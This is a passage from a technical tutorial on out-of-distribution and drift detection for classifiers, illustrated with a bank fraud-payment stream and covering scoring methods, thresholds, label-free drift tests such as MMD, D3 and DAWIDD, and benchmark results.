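An OOD detector gives each input a score and flags the input if the score crosses a threshold. Many detectors compute the score from the classifier already in use. A neural network classifier first converts the input into features, a list of numbers that summarise it, and then computes a raw value for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

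The simplest score is the highest of these probabilities, known as the maximum softmax probability or MSP:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c\, p(c\,|\,x)$$

A low value means that the classifier has low confidence in its chosen class, and the detector treats this as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. That inference is unreliable in the payment stream, where a perfectly trained classifier gives small payments a 99% probability of being genuine and large ones 90%. Any threshold between these values would flag every large payment as unfamiliar, which is 20% of the stream normally and 50% in a busy shopping season.

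The energy score uses the logits directly, written here as f:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_c \exp f_c(x)$$

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, while the energy also depends on their overall size. Logits of 6 and 1 give a highest probability of 99.3%, and so do logits of 2 and −3. Their energies are −6.0 and −2.0, so the detector is more likely to flag the second input as out-of-distribution. This helps if the network tends to produce larger logits for inputs like those in its training data.

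Other scores measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. The Mahalanobis distance is the best known:

$$d(x) = \min_c\, (z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

Here z is the feature vector of the input, μ is the average feature vector of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how training features spread around their class averages. A deviation counts more in directions where training features vary little. Nearest-neighbour scores instead use the distance to the closest training examples, so they don't assume that each class forms a single cluster around its average.

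None of these scores shows why an input is unfamiliar. Jaziri and colleagues tested several detectors on a classifier of small photographs. The detectors separated familiar images from OOD ones well, but the scores for different kinds of OOD image overlapped too much to identify the kind. They also proved that this is a general limit of single-number scores, because different distributions of inputs can produce exactly the same distribution of scores. A flagged payment might therefore belong to a new class or be a familiar kind of payment in a new format, and these need different responses.

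### Thresholds and base rates

*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) explains that familiar data are enough to set a threshold. A bank can score 10,000 familiar payments that it kept out of training and set the threshold to flag 500 of them. The false-flag rate on new payments will then be about 5% as long as familiar payments keep the same distribution. However, the bank cannot use familiar data to determine what share of OOD inputs the detector will catch.

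Researchers test OOD detectors on benchmarks with known OOD inputs. They usually summarize the results with the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged, across all thresholds. The AUROC equals the probability that a random OOD input scores as less familiar than a random in-distribution one, so 50% is no better than chance. FPR@95 is also common. It is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. On *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a difficult benchmark of photographs, the best combination of a supervised model and a detector accepted 64.4% of the OOD images at that threshold.

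Neither measure takes into account how rare OOD inputs are. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 payments are OOD, and a detector catches 80 of these 100. With a false-flag rate of 5%, it also flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar payments. If virtual drift raises that rate to 20%, it flags 1,980 of them:

| | False-flag rate 5% | False-flag rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| OOD payments flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Familiar payments flagged | 495 | 1,980 |
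| All flags | 575 | 2,060 |
| Share of flags that are right | 14% | 4% |

The last row is the detector's precision. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) gives the general formula, in which π is the share of OOD inputs, TPR is the share of them that the detector catches, and FPR is the false-flag rate:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

For half of the flags to be right, the bank would need a false-flag rate of about 0.8%. A detector that caught only 35.6% of OOD payments, the best rate on *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, would have a precision of 7% even without drift. The same arithmetic can change which detector is best. *Fusion Under Component Failure* calculates that if 1% of the images in a stream are AI-generated, one detector of such images would have a precision of 57% and an ensemble of several detectors only 13%, because the ensemble's false-flag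 rate is 9.4 times as high.

If the scores of familiar payments follow a normal distribution, drift that moves them only 0.8 standard deviations towards the threshold raises the false-flag rate from 5% to 20%. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set thresholds for a 10% false-flag rate using training data, and measured 19.4% on familiar test data, averaged over many combinations of models and data sets. Recalibrating the threshold on new examples of familiar data can solve this. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tested a detector of adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered to cause errors. The threshold was set for 5% false flags, but the detector flagged too many harmless images when they were heavily pixelated or noisy. New thresholds brought the rate back to between 4.5% and 5.4%.

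To recalibrate the detector, the bank needs a sample of payments that it knows are familiar, but a sample from a drifting stream may also contain OOD payments. In the example above, drift raises the total share of flagged payments from 5.75% to 20.6%. The total would be the same if familiar payments had not changed but OOD payments had increased from 1% to about 21% of the stream. In the first case, the bank should set a new threshold. In the second, the detector is working and the bank has a serious problem, so resetting the threshold would hide many of the payments that it most needs to see.

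Balachandran proved that without labels, drift and OOD inputs can be impossible to tell apart. Suppose 5% of a stream is OOD, and these inputs look exactly like the most unusual tenth of the familiar ones. The OOD inputs and their lookalikes then make up 14.5% of the stream (5% plus a tenth of the other 95%). The same stream could also consist entirely of familiar inputs that have drifted, in which case every flag would be false. A procedure that must keep false flags below 10% in that case can flag at most 10% of the stream, so it can catch at most 10/14.5, or 69%, of the OOD inputs. This limit is a worst case, since real OOD inputs are usually easier to distinguish, but a bank can't know in advance how much easier.

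### Whether detectors measure the right thing

A more basic criticism is that most scores do not measure whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a high class probability shows only that the classifier strongly favours one known class, and a short distance shows only that the input's features resemble those of earlier inputs. A classifier trained to separate cats from dogs, for example, need not learn what distinguishes either from an aeroplane.

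Both kinds of score failed in their experiments. They trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because the network gave dogs much the same features as cats. They also tested classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, on familiar images that contained objects from more than one class. The classifiers were unsure which label to choose, so scores based on uncertainty could hardly tell these images from OOD ones, with an AUROC of about 0.6. At the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, such scores also accepted over 60% of OOD images on average across 14 models.

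Some of this error is unavoidable for any method that uses the same features. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and OOD images, and it still could not separate them fully. A real detector would not have the OOD images to train on. Larger models reduced this error only slowly.

Modelling the familiar data directly doesn't solve the problem either, because an input can be improbable under the training distribution and even more improbable under any plausible alternative. The quantity that matters is a ratio:

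$$s^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)}$$

Zhang and Wischik had already argued in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that this likelihood ratio is the principled score. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that it is principled because no other score catches more OOD inputs at the same false-flag rate. The ratio does not depend on the classifier's task.

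Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with familiar and OOD inputs that are normally distributed around 0 and 2, respectively, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data rates −2 and 2 as equally unusual, although nearly all inputs near −2 are familiar. Its AUROC is 0.86, compared with 0.92 for the ratio, which rates only high values as suspicious. But calculating the ratio requires knowing where the OOD inputs lie, which the bank usually doesn't know.

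The obvious remedies have drawbacks. One is to train the classifier on examples of OOD inputs and teach it to be unsure about them. When Li and colleagues tried this, accuracy on covariate-shifted images of known classes fell by more than 10%. Another is to add a class for "anything else", but this worked only when the training examples resembled the later OOD inputs. Li and colleagues conclude that developers should first decide whether a classifier should flag a changed input or classify it correctly. This is good advice for a bank with new card terminals, because flagging every genuine payment in the new format would be of little use.

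Two later papers accept the critique and build on it. Jaziri and colleagues replace the single score with several statistics, which also let them estimate the kind of shift. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, studies a different problem, mistakes in how researchers build benchmarks, and calls the critique complementary. A detector for scanned documents had an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance, because memos, the supposedly OOD class, were in its training data. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911. Faulty benchmarks therefore explain some apparent failures of OOD detectors. But the corrected tests also support Li and colleagues, since a classifier with access to OOD labels still found information in the features that no unsupervised detector could fully use.

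Better training can reduce the problem without removing it. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) trained classifiers with guidance from a teacher network. A Mahalanobis detector then accepted 13.9% of OOD images from unrelated domains, down from 25.6%. The paper describes detecting new classes within the same domain as "largely unsolved". That case matters more to a bank, because a new type of fraud will still look like a payment.

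### Tracking familiar and unfamiliar inputs together

A detector can make up for the missing information by learning about OOD inputs from the stream itself. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, designed DART to do this in streams whose conditions change. They assume that the OOD inputs in a short stretch of the stream resemble one another, and that new conditions affect familiar and OOD inputs alike. For example, a self-driving car may meet an unknown type of vehicle but not a medical scan, and rain will change how both known and unknown vehicles look.

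DART keeps two prototypes, which are average feature vectors, one for familiar inputs and one for OOD inputs. It leaves the classifier unchanged and uses no labels or training data. It processes the stream in batches:

1. In the first batch, it splits the inputs into two groups by their highest class probability, at the point that best separates high values from low ones. The average features of each group become the first prototypes.
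2. In each later batch, it scores every input by its relative distance from the two prototypes.
3. It splits the batch again using the new scores, discards inputs far from their prototype and averages the rest of each group.
4. It moves each old prototype part of the way towards the new average.

The score in step 2 is:

$$\text{RDS}(x) = 1 - \frac{d_{\text{familiar}}}{d_{\text{familiar}} + d_{\text{OOD}}}$$

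An input at distance 2 from the familiar prototype and 6 from the OOD prototype scores 0.75, and one halfway between them scores 0.5. If rain moves the prototypes and the input by the same amount, the score stays the same. Relative distance roughly approximates the likelihood ratio, which may explain why it can outperform scores based on familiar data alone.

Two further steps make DART more stable. It averages scores from several layers of the network, because blur and noise affect different layers. It also periodically compares the prototypes with the inputs that have high class probabilities, and swaps the prototypes if they have changed places. Without this check, some kinds of noise reversed the prototypes and detection failed.

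Lee and colleagues tested DART with ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, as the familiar data. Each had five other image collections as sources of OOD inputs. They applied 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and simulated weather, to familiar and OOD images alike, and made half of each batch OOD. The table compares DART's average AUROC with that of the best of 19 other methods:

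| Familiar data | DART | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, corrupted | 89.05% | 80.01% |
| ImageNet, clean | 96.13% | 91.03% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 77.69% | 83.56% |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 89.78% | 91.93% |

On corrupted ImageNet, DART beat the next best method by 9 percentage points, but its lead varied with the source of the OOD images. It reached 99.4% on photographs of textures, against 84.1% for the best alternative, but led by less than one point on the hardest collection. On CIFAR-100, DART had a lower AUROC than OODD but needed much less computation and memory. OODD stores examples of apparent OOD inputs as it runs.

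Detectors that compared inputs with stored training features did very badly on corrupted ImageNet. The AUROC of one version of the Mahalanobis distance fell from 80.6% on clean images to 26.3% on corrupted ones, so it rated a corrupted ImageNet image as less familiar than an OOD image about three times out of four. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the ranking is wrong. Virtual drift can therefore harm a detector more than the base-rate example suggests.

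A payment stream would be harder for DART than these tests were. If 1% of inputs are OOD, a batch of 200 payments contains two on average, and DART's rule, which always splits a batch into two groups, may put many familiar payments with them. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that very unbalanced batches can destabilise the prototypes, but report that tracking remains reliable with 1% OOD inputs if it starts from a good initial estimate. DART also relies on OOD inputs resembling one another. When the researchers mixed all five OOD sources in one batch, its AUROC fell to 68.1%. DART also cannot detect real drift, because it never compares predictions with labels.

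Any detector that learns from its own unlabelled decisions also risks reinforcing its mistakes. Balachandran studied this in detectors that store apparent OOD inputs, as OODD does. If a batch contains no OOD inputs, such a detector may store unusual familiar ones instead. Similar familiar inputs then look more suspicious, so it stores more of them. If the chance of a wrong addition is a when the store is clean, and rises in proportion b to the share of wrong entries already there, that share settles at:

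$$\rho^* = \frac{a}{1-b}$$

Balachandran measured b at about 0.95. At that value, even a 4.5% chance of error with a clean store eventually leads to a store that is 90% wrong. When OOD inputs made up 1% of the stream and arrived in bursts, storing examples made detection worse than leaving the detector unchanged in all 96 settings tested. He kept the wrong share at or below about 11% by judging each candidate against a fixed reserve of familiar data instead of the growing store.

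The experiments did not include DART, which keeps averages instead of a store and has its own safeguards. They used images, text and documents, but Balachandran names fraud monitoring as a natural setting for the same problem, and a bank's OOD payments would probably be rare and arrive in bursts. A bank using a self-updating detector should therefore run an unchanged copy alongside it and investigate when their results begin to differ.

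## Detecting change when labels are missing

A bank that waits weeks for its fraud labels can still compare this week's payments with last month's, but no such comparison can detect real drift unless the inputs change too.

### The limit of unlabelled data

The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose a monitor computes a statistic g from the n inputs in a window and raises an alarm when the result falls in some set A. The statistic could be the share of large payments, the classifier's average confidence or how often two classifiers disagree. If the inputs have the same joint distribution before and after a change, then g has the same distribution too:

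$$P_{\text{after}}\big(g(X_1,\dots,X_n)\in A\big) = P_{\text{before}}\big(g(X_1,\dots,X_n)\in A\big)$$

The left side is the chance of detecting the change, and the right side is the chance of a false alarm. A monitor that raises false alarms in 1% of windows therefore detects pure real drift in 1% of windows, which is no better than raising alarms at random. Larger windows don't help, and neither do the classifier's scores, because a fixed classifier computes them from the inputs alone.

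The argument assumes that the classifier stays the same, since retraining it on new labels would let information about those labels into its scores. It also assumes that the joint distribution of all the inputs in the window stays the same. If thieves start making large payments in quick runs, the share of large payments may stay at 20%, but a monitor could still detect the runs. If payments are independent of one another, an unchanged P(X) is enough.

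Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, gives a more general bound that also covers changes in the inputs:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \tfrac{1}{2}(1+\delta)$$

A monitor's balanced accuracy is the average of the share of changed windows it flags and the share of unchanged windows it leaves alone. Without labels, balanced accuracy cannot exceed (1 + δ)/2, where δ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new input distributions assign to the same event. If large payments rise from 20% to 25% of the stream, δ is 0.05 for a single payment, so the bound is 52.5%. For a window of 1,000 independent payments, δ is about 0.94 and the bound rises to 97%. Under pure real drift, the input distribution does not change, so δ is zero and the bound is 50% for any window size.

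Sanderink illustrated this with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A second model predicted the classifier's loss on each image without access to its label. In the first test, 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity produced 95 batches of 10,000 images. The average predicted loss had an AUROC of 0.955 for detecting batches on which the actual loss had more than doubled. The second test kept the images the same and changed their labels in 95 random ways. The actual loss ranged from 0.46 to 16.3, but the predicted loss did not change, so the AUROC was exactly 0.500.

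Seven other methods of estimating accuracy without labels also fell to 0.500, from at least 0.998 on the corrupted images. One of them measured disagreement between two models, which depends only on the inputs and so provides no independent evidence. As Sanderink acknowledges, the result of the second test was certain in advance, so the test illustrates the proof but adds no evidence for it.

### What further assumptions allow

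The bank can learn more from unlabelled data if it makes an assumption about how labels change along with inputs. Suppose large payments have risen from 20% to 25% of the total. If the posterior has not changed, the overall fraud rate is now 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 10% = 3.25%, and the bank should still hold no payments. If the bank instead assumes label shift, large payments still make up 71.4% of frauds and 18.5% of genuine payments, so an overall share of 25% implies that 12.2% of payments are fraudulent. By Bayes' rule, the fraud rate among large payments is then 35%, and the bank should hold all of them. The two assumptions lead to opposite decisions, and the bank cannot tell from the inputs which one is right.

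Methods that estimate a classifier's accuracy without labels rely on assumptions of the first kind. Sanderink proves that the average predicted loss tracks the true average loss if the inputs are not strongly correlated and the predictions stay correct on average under the new conditions, apart from a constant error. The average fraud estimate in the payment stream behaves similarly. It correctly rises to 5.5% when large payments grow to half of the total, but it stays at 2.8% when fraudsters turn to large payments and the true rate rises to 6.8%.

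Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) note in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* that a monitor can detect real drift without labels when P(X) changes along with P(Y|X), which they call "mixture drift". People often hope that real drift will change the inputs in this way, but the change may be very small. When fraud doubles in the payment stream, the share of large payments rises only from 20% to 21.5%. The bank would need about 10,000 payments in each window to have an even chance of detecting this at the 1% significance level. It also couldn't tell from the alarm that fraud was the cause.

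Early outcomes can help detect change when full labels arrive slowly. Sanderink studied a model that ranked shares by their expected returns over 20 trading days. An alarm based on returns from only part of that period came a median of 25 trading days earlier than one based on a slow-moving average of completed outcomes. Similarly, a bank could count customers' first complaints without waiting for the disputes to end. This method still uses labels, because a complaint is an early and imperfect label.

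### A general procedure

Most detectors that work without labels follow the same four stages, which Hinder and colleagues adapt from an earlier review:

1. Choose the data to compare, usually a reference window and a recent window.
2. Describe each window, for example by counting the payments in each size band.
3. Measure the difference between the descriptions.
4. Calibrate the alarm by working out how large a difference chance alone would produce.

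In the first stage, the recent window moves forward with the stream, but the reference window can either stay fixed or follow behind. The choice matters most for slow drift. If the share of large payments rises by one percentage point a month, comparing adjacent months always shows a difference of one point, while comparing December with January shows 11. But a fixed reference becomes outdated once the bank has adapted its classifier to a change, so the bank must replace it. Longer windows make the comparison more reliable but delay the alarm.

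The second stage determines which changes a detector can find. Bins can be made by dividing every feature into ranges, but 50 features with two ranges each would give about 10¹⁵ bins, nearly all of them empty. In *Concept Drift Detection via Equal Intensity k-means Space Partitioning*, Liu, Lu and Zhang (2020) instead group the data into clusters with similar numbers of examples. They also warn that gains and losses within a bin can cancel out. If payments between 50 and 100 euros become less common near 50 and more common near 100, a single bin for the whole range may contain the same number of payments as before.

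Hinder and colleagues argue that this choice of description affects performance more than the choice of distance in the third stage. They advise using as much knowledge of the application as possible. For example, a bank that expects thieves to test stolen cards with rapid small purchases should include the time since each card's last payment among its features.

Some tests are calibrated with a formula for the differences that chance produces. Others use permutation, in which the bank pools the payments from both windows, shuffles them, splits them into two new windows and measures the difference again. The bank repeats this a few thousand times, and the p-value is the share of shuffled differences at least as large as the real one. A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

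### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test asks whether two sets of examples could plausibly have come from the same distribution. In the payment stream, suppose the reference window has 200 large payments out of 1,000 and the recent window has 250 out of 1,000. The simplest test compares the two shares:

$$z = \frac{\hat p_2-\hat p_1}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

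The pooled share $\hat p$ is 0.225, so the denominator is 0.0187 and z is about 2.7. The p-value is about 0.007, so the difference is significant at the 1% level. Pearson's chi-square test, which Liu and colleagues apply to their clusters, extends this calculation to any number of bins. With two bins, its statistic is 7.17, which is the square of z, and the p-value is the same.

Because of random variation, a test with windows of this size has only a 54% chance of raising an alarm at the 1% level when the true share rises from 20% to 25%, so the bank could have missed this change. If fraudsters switch to large payments instead, P(X) doesn't change and the chance of an alarm stays at 1%.

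For exact amounts, the bank can use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. It calculates the share of payments at or below every possible amount in each window, and takes the largest gap between the two:

$$D = \sup_x \left|\hat F_{\text{recent}}(x)-\hat F_{\text{reference}}(x)\right|$$

If the largest gap occurs at 80 euros, where the shares are 60% in the reference window and 52% in the recent one, D is 0.08. With 1,000 payments in each window, the p-value is about 0.003. The test needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but its usual formula holds only for continuous values. The formula would give a p-value of 0.16 instead of 0.007 for the two payment sizes, so the test would miss the change.

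The KS test handles one feature at a time, so it misses changes that affect only how features combine. Suppose 20% of payments are large, half of all payments are online, and half of the large ones are online. If all large payments move online and enough small ones move to shops, the overall shares remain at 20% and 50%, so separate tests of size and location would find no change.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all features together. It starts from a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two examples are, and combines three averages:

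$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')}+\overline{k(y,y')}-2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

Here x and x′ come from the reference window, and y and y′ from the recent one. If the windows have the same distribution, examples are on average as similar across windows as within them, and the result is close to zero. For example, let k be 1 when two payments are the same size and 0 otherwise. A random pair of reference payments matches with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The probability is 0.625 for two recent payments and 0.65 for one from each window, so MMD² is 0.68 + 0.625 − 2 × 0.65 = 0.005. A permutation test then checks whether this value is larger than chance would produce.

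With many numerical features, a common choice is the radial basis function kernel, in which similarity falls smoothly as the distance between two examples grows:

$$k(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The width σ determines how close two examples must be to count as similar. If σ is too large, all payments look alike, and if it is too small, each payment resembles only itself.

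MMD takes a lot of computation because it compares every example with every other. Tan and colleagues reduce this by dividing the data into batches. They measure the distance from each batch of training data to a reference batch and to a recent batch, then use a paired t-test to check whether the two sets of distances differ on average. Comparing two sets of 5,000 examples directly takes 25 million kernel calculations, while comparing 50 pairs of 100-example batches takes 500,000 and needs no permutations. In their simulations, the batched test had more statistical power than the full test given the same limited computing time.

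### Repeated tests and false alarms

A p-value of 0.007 is weaker evidence of change if the bank has tested many features. With 50 features and a 1% limit for each, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is 39% if the features are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable overall error rate by the number of tests. To keep the overall rate at 5%, a feature's p-value must be at most 0.05/50 = 0.001 to trigger an alarm, so the rise from 200 to 250 large payments no longer triggers one. The bank would need about 1,510 payments in each window for the same change in the share of large payments to reach this limit.

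Testing every day also produces false alarms, even with a single feature. At the 1% level, daily tests produce 3.65 false alarms a year on average (365 × 0.01). If every test uses the same reference window, these alarms tend to cluster, because an unrepresentative reference differs from every later window.

Correcting for both features and days would require a p-value below 0.05/(50 × 365), or about 0.000003. With 1,000 payments in each window, the share of large payments would have to reach about 29% to trigger an alarm. Most banks would do better to accept some false alarms and investigate them quickly than to miss smaller changes.

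ShapeDD, which Hinder and colleagues helped develop, reduces the number of significance tests. It calculates MMD between adjacent windows as they move along the stream. An abrupt change makes this value rise and fall in a characteristic shape, and ShapeDD tests only where it finds that shape. The method suits isolated, abrupt changes because gradual drift and changes in quick succession do not produce the same shape.

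Correlation between payments can cause still more false alarms. Sanderink gives the variance of an average of N values with variance σ² and average pairwise correlation ρ:

$$\text{Var}(\bar g) = \sigma^2\left[\frac{1}{N}+\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\rho\right]$$

If payments on the same day have an average correlation of 0.01, perhaps because they share a weekday or a sales promotion, 1,000 of them carry as much information as 91 independent payments. The z-value of 2.7 in the example falls to about 0.8. Ordinary permutation tests don't solve this problem because shuffling single payments destroys the correlation. One remedy is to shuffle whole days instead.

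Very large windows have the opposite drawback, because even trivial changes become statistically significant. With a million payments in each window, a rise in the share of large payments from 20.0% to 20.2% gives a p-value of about 0.0004. The change is probably real but hardly matters to the bank, so the bank should set a minimum size of change as well as a p-value threshold.

### D3: training a classifier to tell old data from new

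D3, the Discriminative Drift Detector, turns the comparison into a classification task. If a classifier can tell which window an example came from, the two windows must differ. The method has four steps:

1. Give every example in the reference window the artificial label "old" and every example in the recent window the label "new".
2. Train a simple classifier on part of this data to predict these labels.
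3. Measure its AUROC on the rest, rotating the parts so that every example serves as test data once.
4. Raise an alarm if the AUROC exceeds a threshold such as 0.7, then discard the old data and start again.

The artificial labels record only when a payment arrived, so D3 needs no fraud labels and remains subject to the limit for unlabelled data.

Because D3 uses a fixed AUROC threshold, it does not become more sensitive to small changes as the windows grow, as a significance test does. When large payments rise from 20% to 25%, the best possible classifier can only label large payments as new and small ones as old. Its AUROC is 0.5 + (0.25 − 0.20)/2 = 0.525, however much data the bank collects. At a threshold of 0.7, D3 would raise no alarm until large payments reached 60% of the total, so it would miss the busy shopping season in which they reach 50%, unless other features changed too. The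 threshold prevents alarms over trivial changes in large windows, but the bank must decide in advance how large a change it wants to detect.

The type of classifier also matters. If all large payments move online while the overall shares of large payments and online payments stay the same, a linear model such as logistic regression cannot separate old payments from new ones, and its AUROC stays at 0.5. A decision tree that uses size and location together could reach 0.63. In experiments by Hinder and colleagues, logistic regression did better on simple artificial data, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, did better on more complex data. A nearest-neighbour classifier did best on one data set and worst on another.

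### DAWIDD: testing whether data depend on time

Two-sample tests and D3 require someone to choose where the old data end and the new data begin, and a poor choice can hide a change. Suppose the share of large payments rises from 20% to 25%, but only after the first 700 of the 1,000 payments in the recent window. That window then contains 21.5% large payments on average, and z is 0.8, compared with 2.7 if the rise had covered the whole window. A temporary change can also be missed completely, because if the share rises to 30% for only the last 500 payments of the reference window and the first 500 of the recent one, both windows average 25%.

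DAWIDD (Dynamic Adaptive Window Independence Drift Detection) avoids the split by using the equivalence between drift and dependence on time. It treats each payment's time of arrival as a variable and tests whether it is independent of the payment's features:

1. Take one window of n examples and record each one's time, or simply its position from 1 to n.
2. Build a matrix K_X of the similarities between all pairs of examples, and a matrix K_T of the similarities between their times.
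3. Calculate how closely the two matrices correspond.
4. Shuffle the times many times and repeat the calculation to see what chance would produce.

The statistic in step 3 is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. Hinder and colleagues give its estimate, up to scaling, as:

$$\text{HSIC} \propto \text{trace}(K_X H K_T H), \qquad H = I-\tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

The matrix H centres the similarities, so only departures from their averages count. The result is large if examples close together in time are more alike than examples far apart. With the temporary rise, large payments cluster in the middle of the window, so DAWIDD can detect the dependence on time even though the two halves have the same average.

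DAWIDD makes few assumptions about the form of the drift, so it usually needs more data than a test designed for one kind of change. It also takes a lot of computation, since both matrices have n² entries. The bank can save some of this work by using positions instead of real times, because it can then compute K_T and its shuffled versions once and reuse them for every window.

Like the other tests, DAWIDD detects any dependence on time, including harmless dependence. If customers make more large payments in the evening, a one-day window will show drift every day. The bank can avoid this by using windows of whole weeks or by comparing each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks.

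### Controlled comparisons

Hinder and colleagues compared these methods on three artificial data sets, each with two informative features and, by default, three noise features. Each stream had 750 examples and usually one abrupt change, and the researchers ran every setting 500 times. When the change affected only the correlation between features, KS tests performed close to chance, while kernel-based methods such as MMD and DAWIDD still worked. ShapeDD did particularly well with a single change, which suggests that finding the right point to split the data matters as much as the test itself. The researchers recommend methods that analyse a whole block of data at once, such as DAWIDD, when several changes may occur close together.

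Adding noise features made all the methods much less accurate. For KS tests, this was because each extra feature meant another test, and so another chance of a large difference by accident. For MMD and D3, the noise obscured the real change. A bank should therefore not monitor every available feature just to avoid missing a change.

Detectors that average an anomaly score over a window did worst. To test them, the researchers had to make the changes four times as strong as the default used in the other tests, and they advise against using such detectors to monitor for drift.

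### A benchmark on real streams

Real data are a harder test, partly because researchers rarely know when the data changed. Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024), in *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, reviewed 61 publications and found ten algorithms that needed no labels, handled several continuous features and were described fully enough to reproduce. They tested seven of these on 11 real streams, leaving out two that were too slow and one that depended too much on chance.

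Only one of the streams had known change points separated by stable periods. This was a version of INSECTS with 52,848 examples, 33 features and five abrupt changes. The researchers summarised performance on it with the mean time ratio:

$$\text{MTR} = \frac{\text{mean time between false alarms}}{\text{mean time to detection}}\times(1-\text{share of changes missed})$$

Time here means the number of examples. The table shows the best configuration of each detector, averaged over repeated runs where the method involves chance:

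| Detector | What it compares | Examples between false alarms | Examples to detection | Changes missed | MTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | How well a classifier separates the windows | 20,664 | 92 | 60% | 104.6 |
| BNDM | Each feature's distribution, with a Bayesian test | 4,927 | 146 | 0% | 33.7 |
| SPLL | Likelihood under a model of the reference data | 5,185 | 133 | 20% | 31.2 |
| CSDDM | Distributions within clusters | 2,328 | 220 | 0% | 10.6 |
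| OCDD | Share of outliers | 3,348 | 340 | 20% | 7.9 |
| IBDD | Mean squared difference between the windows | 2,451 | 211 | 40% | 7.0 |
| UDetect | Average spread of the features | 1,446 | 248 | 20% | 4.7 |

D3 won by a wide margin although it missed three of the five changes, because the rarity of its false alarms outweighed the misses in the formula. BNDM found every change, but at 1,000 payments a day it would give a false alarm about every five days, compared with about every three weeks for D3. A bank that loses heavily from undetected drift might well prefer BNDM. The formula also gives no score to a detector with fewer than two false alarms, so a perfect detector would not appear in the ranking.

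These figures are optimistic because Lukats and colleagues used the known change points to select each detector's best settings. They tried 36 combinations of settings for D3 and 72 for IBDD, for example, and describe the top results for D3 and BNDM as possible outliers. However, seven configurations of D3 scored higher than any other detector, so its lead did not depend on one lucky choice. A bank without known change points would have much less information for choosing settings. Poor settings can make a detector useless. UDetect produced no alarms in 45% of its runs, and OCDD produced alarms at regular intervals in 38% of its runs, regardless of the data.

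For the other ten streams, the researchers relied on indirect measures. They ran a classifier alongside each detector, restarted its training after every alarm and measured its accuracy. IBDD had the highest accuracy on five of the 11 streams, despite its low MTR. This is probably because it raised alarms very often, and frequent retraining can help even when the alarms are wrong. On a stream of outdoor objects, predicting the same class as the previous example gave about 90% accuracy, so a classifier that kept forgetting older data had an advantage. On the INSECTS stream in the table, the best accuracies of the seven detectors ranged from 65.4% to 66.6%, too narrow a range to show which one detects drift best.

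A second measure, lift-per-drift, divides the gain in accuracy over a classifier that never adapts by the number of alarms. D3 and SPLL each had the best result on four streams. But this measure favours detectors that raise few alarms, and on seven of the streams it was negatively correlated with accuracy. Lukats and colleagues recommend D3, IBDD or SPLL, depending on which measure matters most. For monitoring, D3 and SPLL are better, since IBDD's main strength was accuracy after frequent retraining.

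The benchmark provides little evidence about gradual drift, because the researchers had no agreed way to match an alarm to a change that lasts for thousands of examples. They also found that most artificial streams in standard software change only P(Y|X), so no detector that works without labels could detect the drift. They therefore built two new artificial streams in which P(X) changes too.

### Image embeddings

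Comparing images pixel by pixel is rarely useful, so monitors often compare embeddings, the feature vectors that a neural network computes from its inputs. Embeddings cannot contain more information about a change than the original images, but they can make the change easier to find in a limited sample. They can also hide a change if they don't depend on the affected part of the image.

In Sanderink's test on corrupted photographs, a simple method based on embeddings worked as well as the trained loss predictor, with an AUROC of 0.961 against 0.955. It fitted a normal distribution to the features from the network's last layer before the output and measured how typical each batch was. The conditions were favourable because every batch had 10,000 images and the corruption more than doubled the loss in 78 of the 95 batches.

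The share-ranking model was a much harder case. It ranked fewer than 100 shares a day, their prices tended to move together, and the relation between features and returns could change without a clear change in the features. Averaging the predicted errors for each day identified the model's bad days with an AUROC of only about 0.55. A measure based mainly on past results, which needed the actual returns, reached 0.72. A bank's payment windows would be much larger than the daily sets of shares, but they could also have correlated inputs and real drift.

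## Detecting change from prediction errors

Once true labels arrive, a bank can compare them with its classifier's predictions and track the error rate. This can reveal real drift even when the distribution of inputs stays the same.

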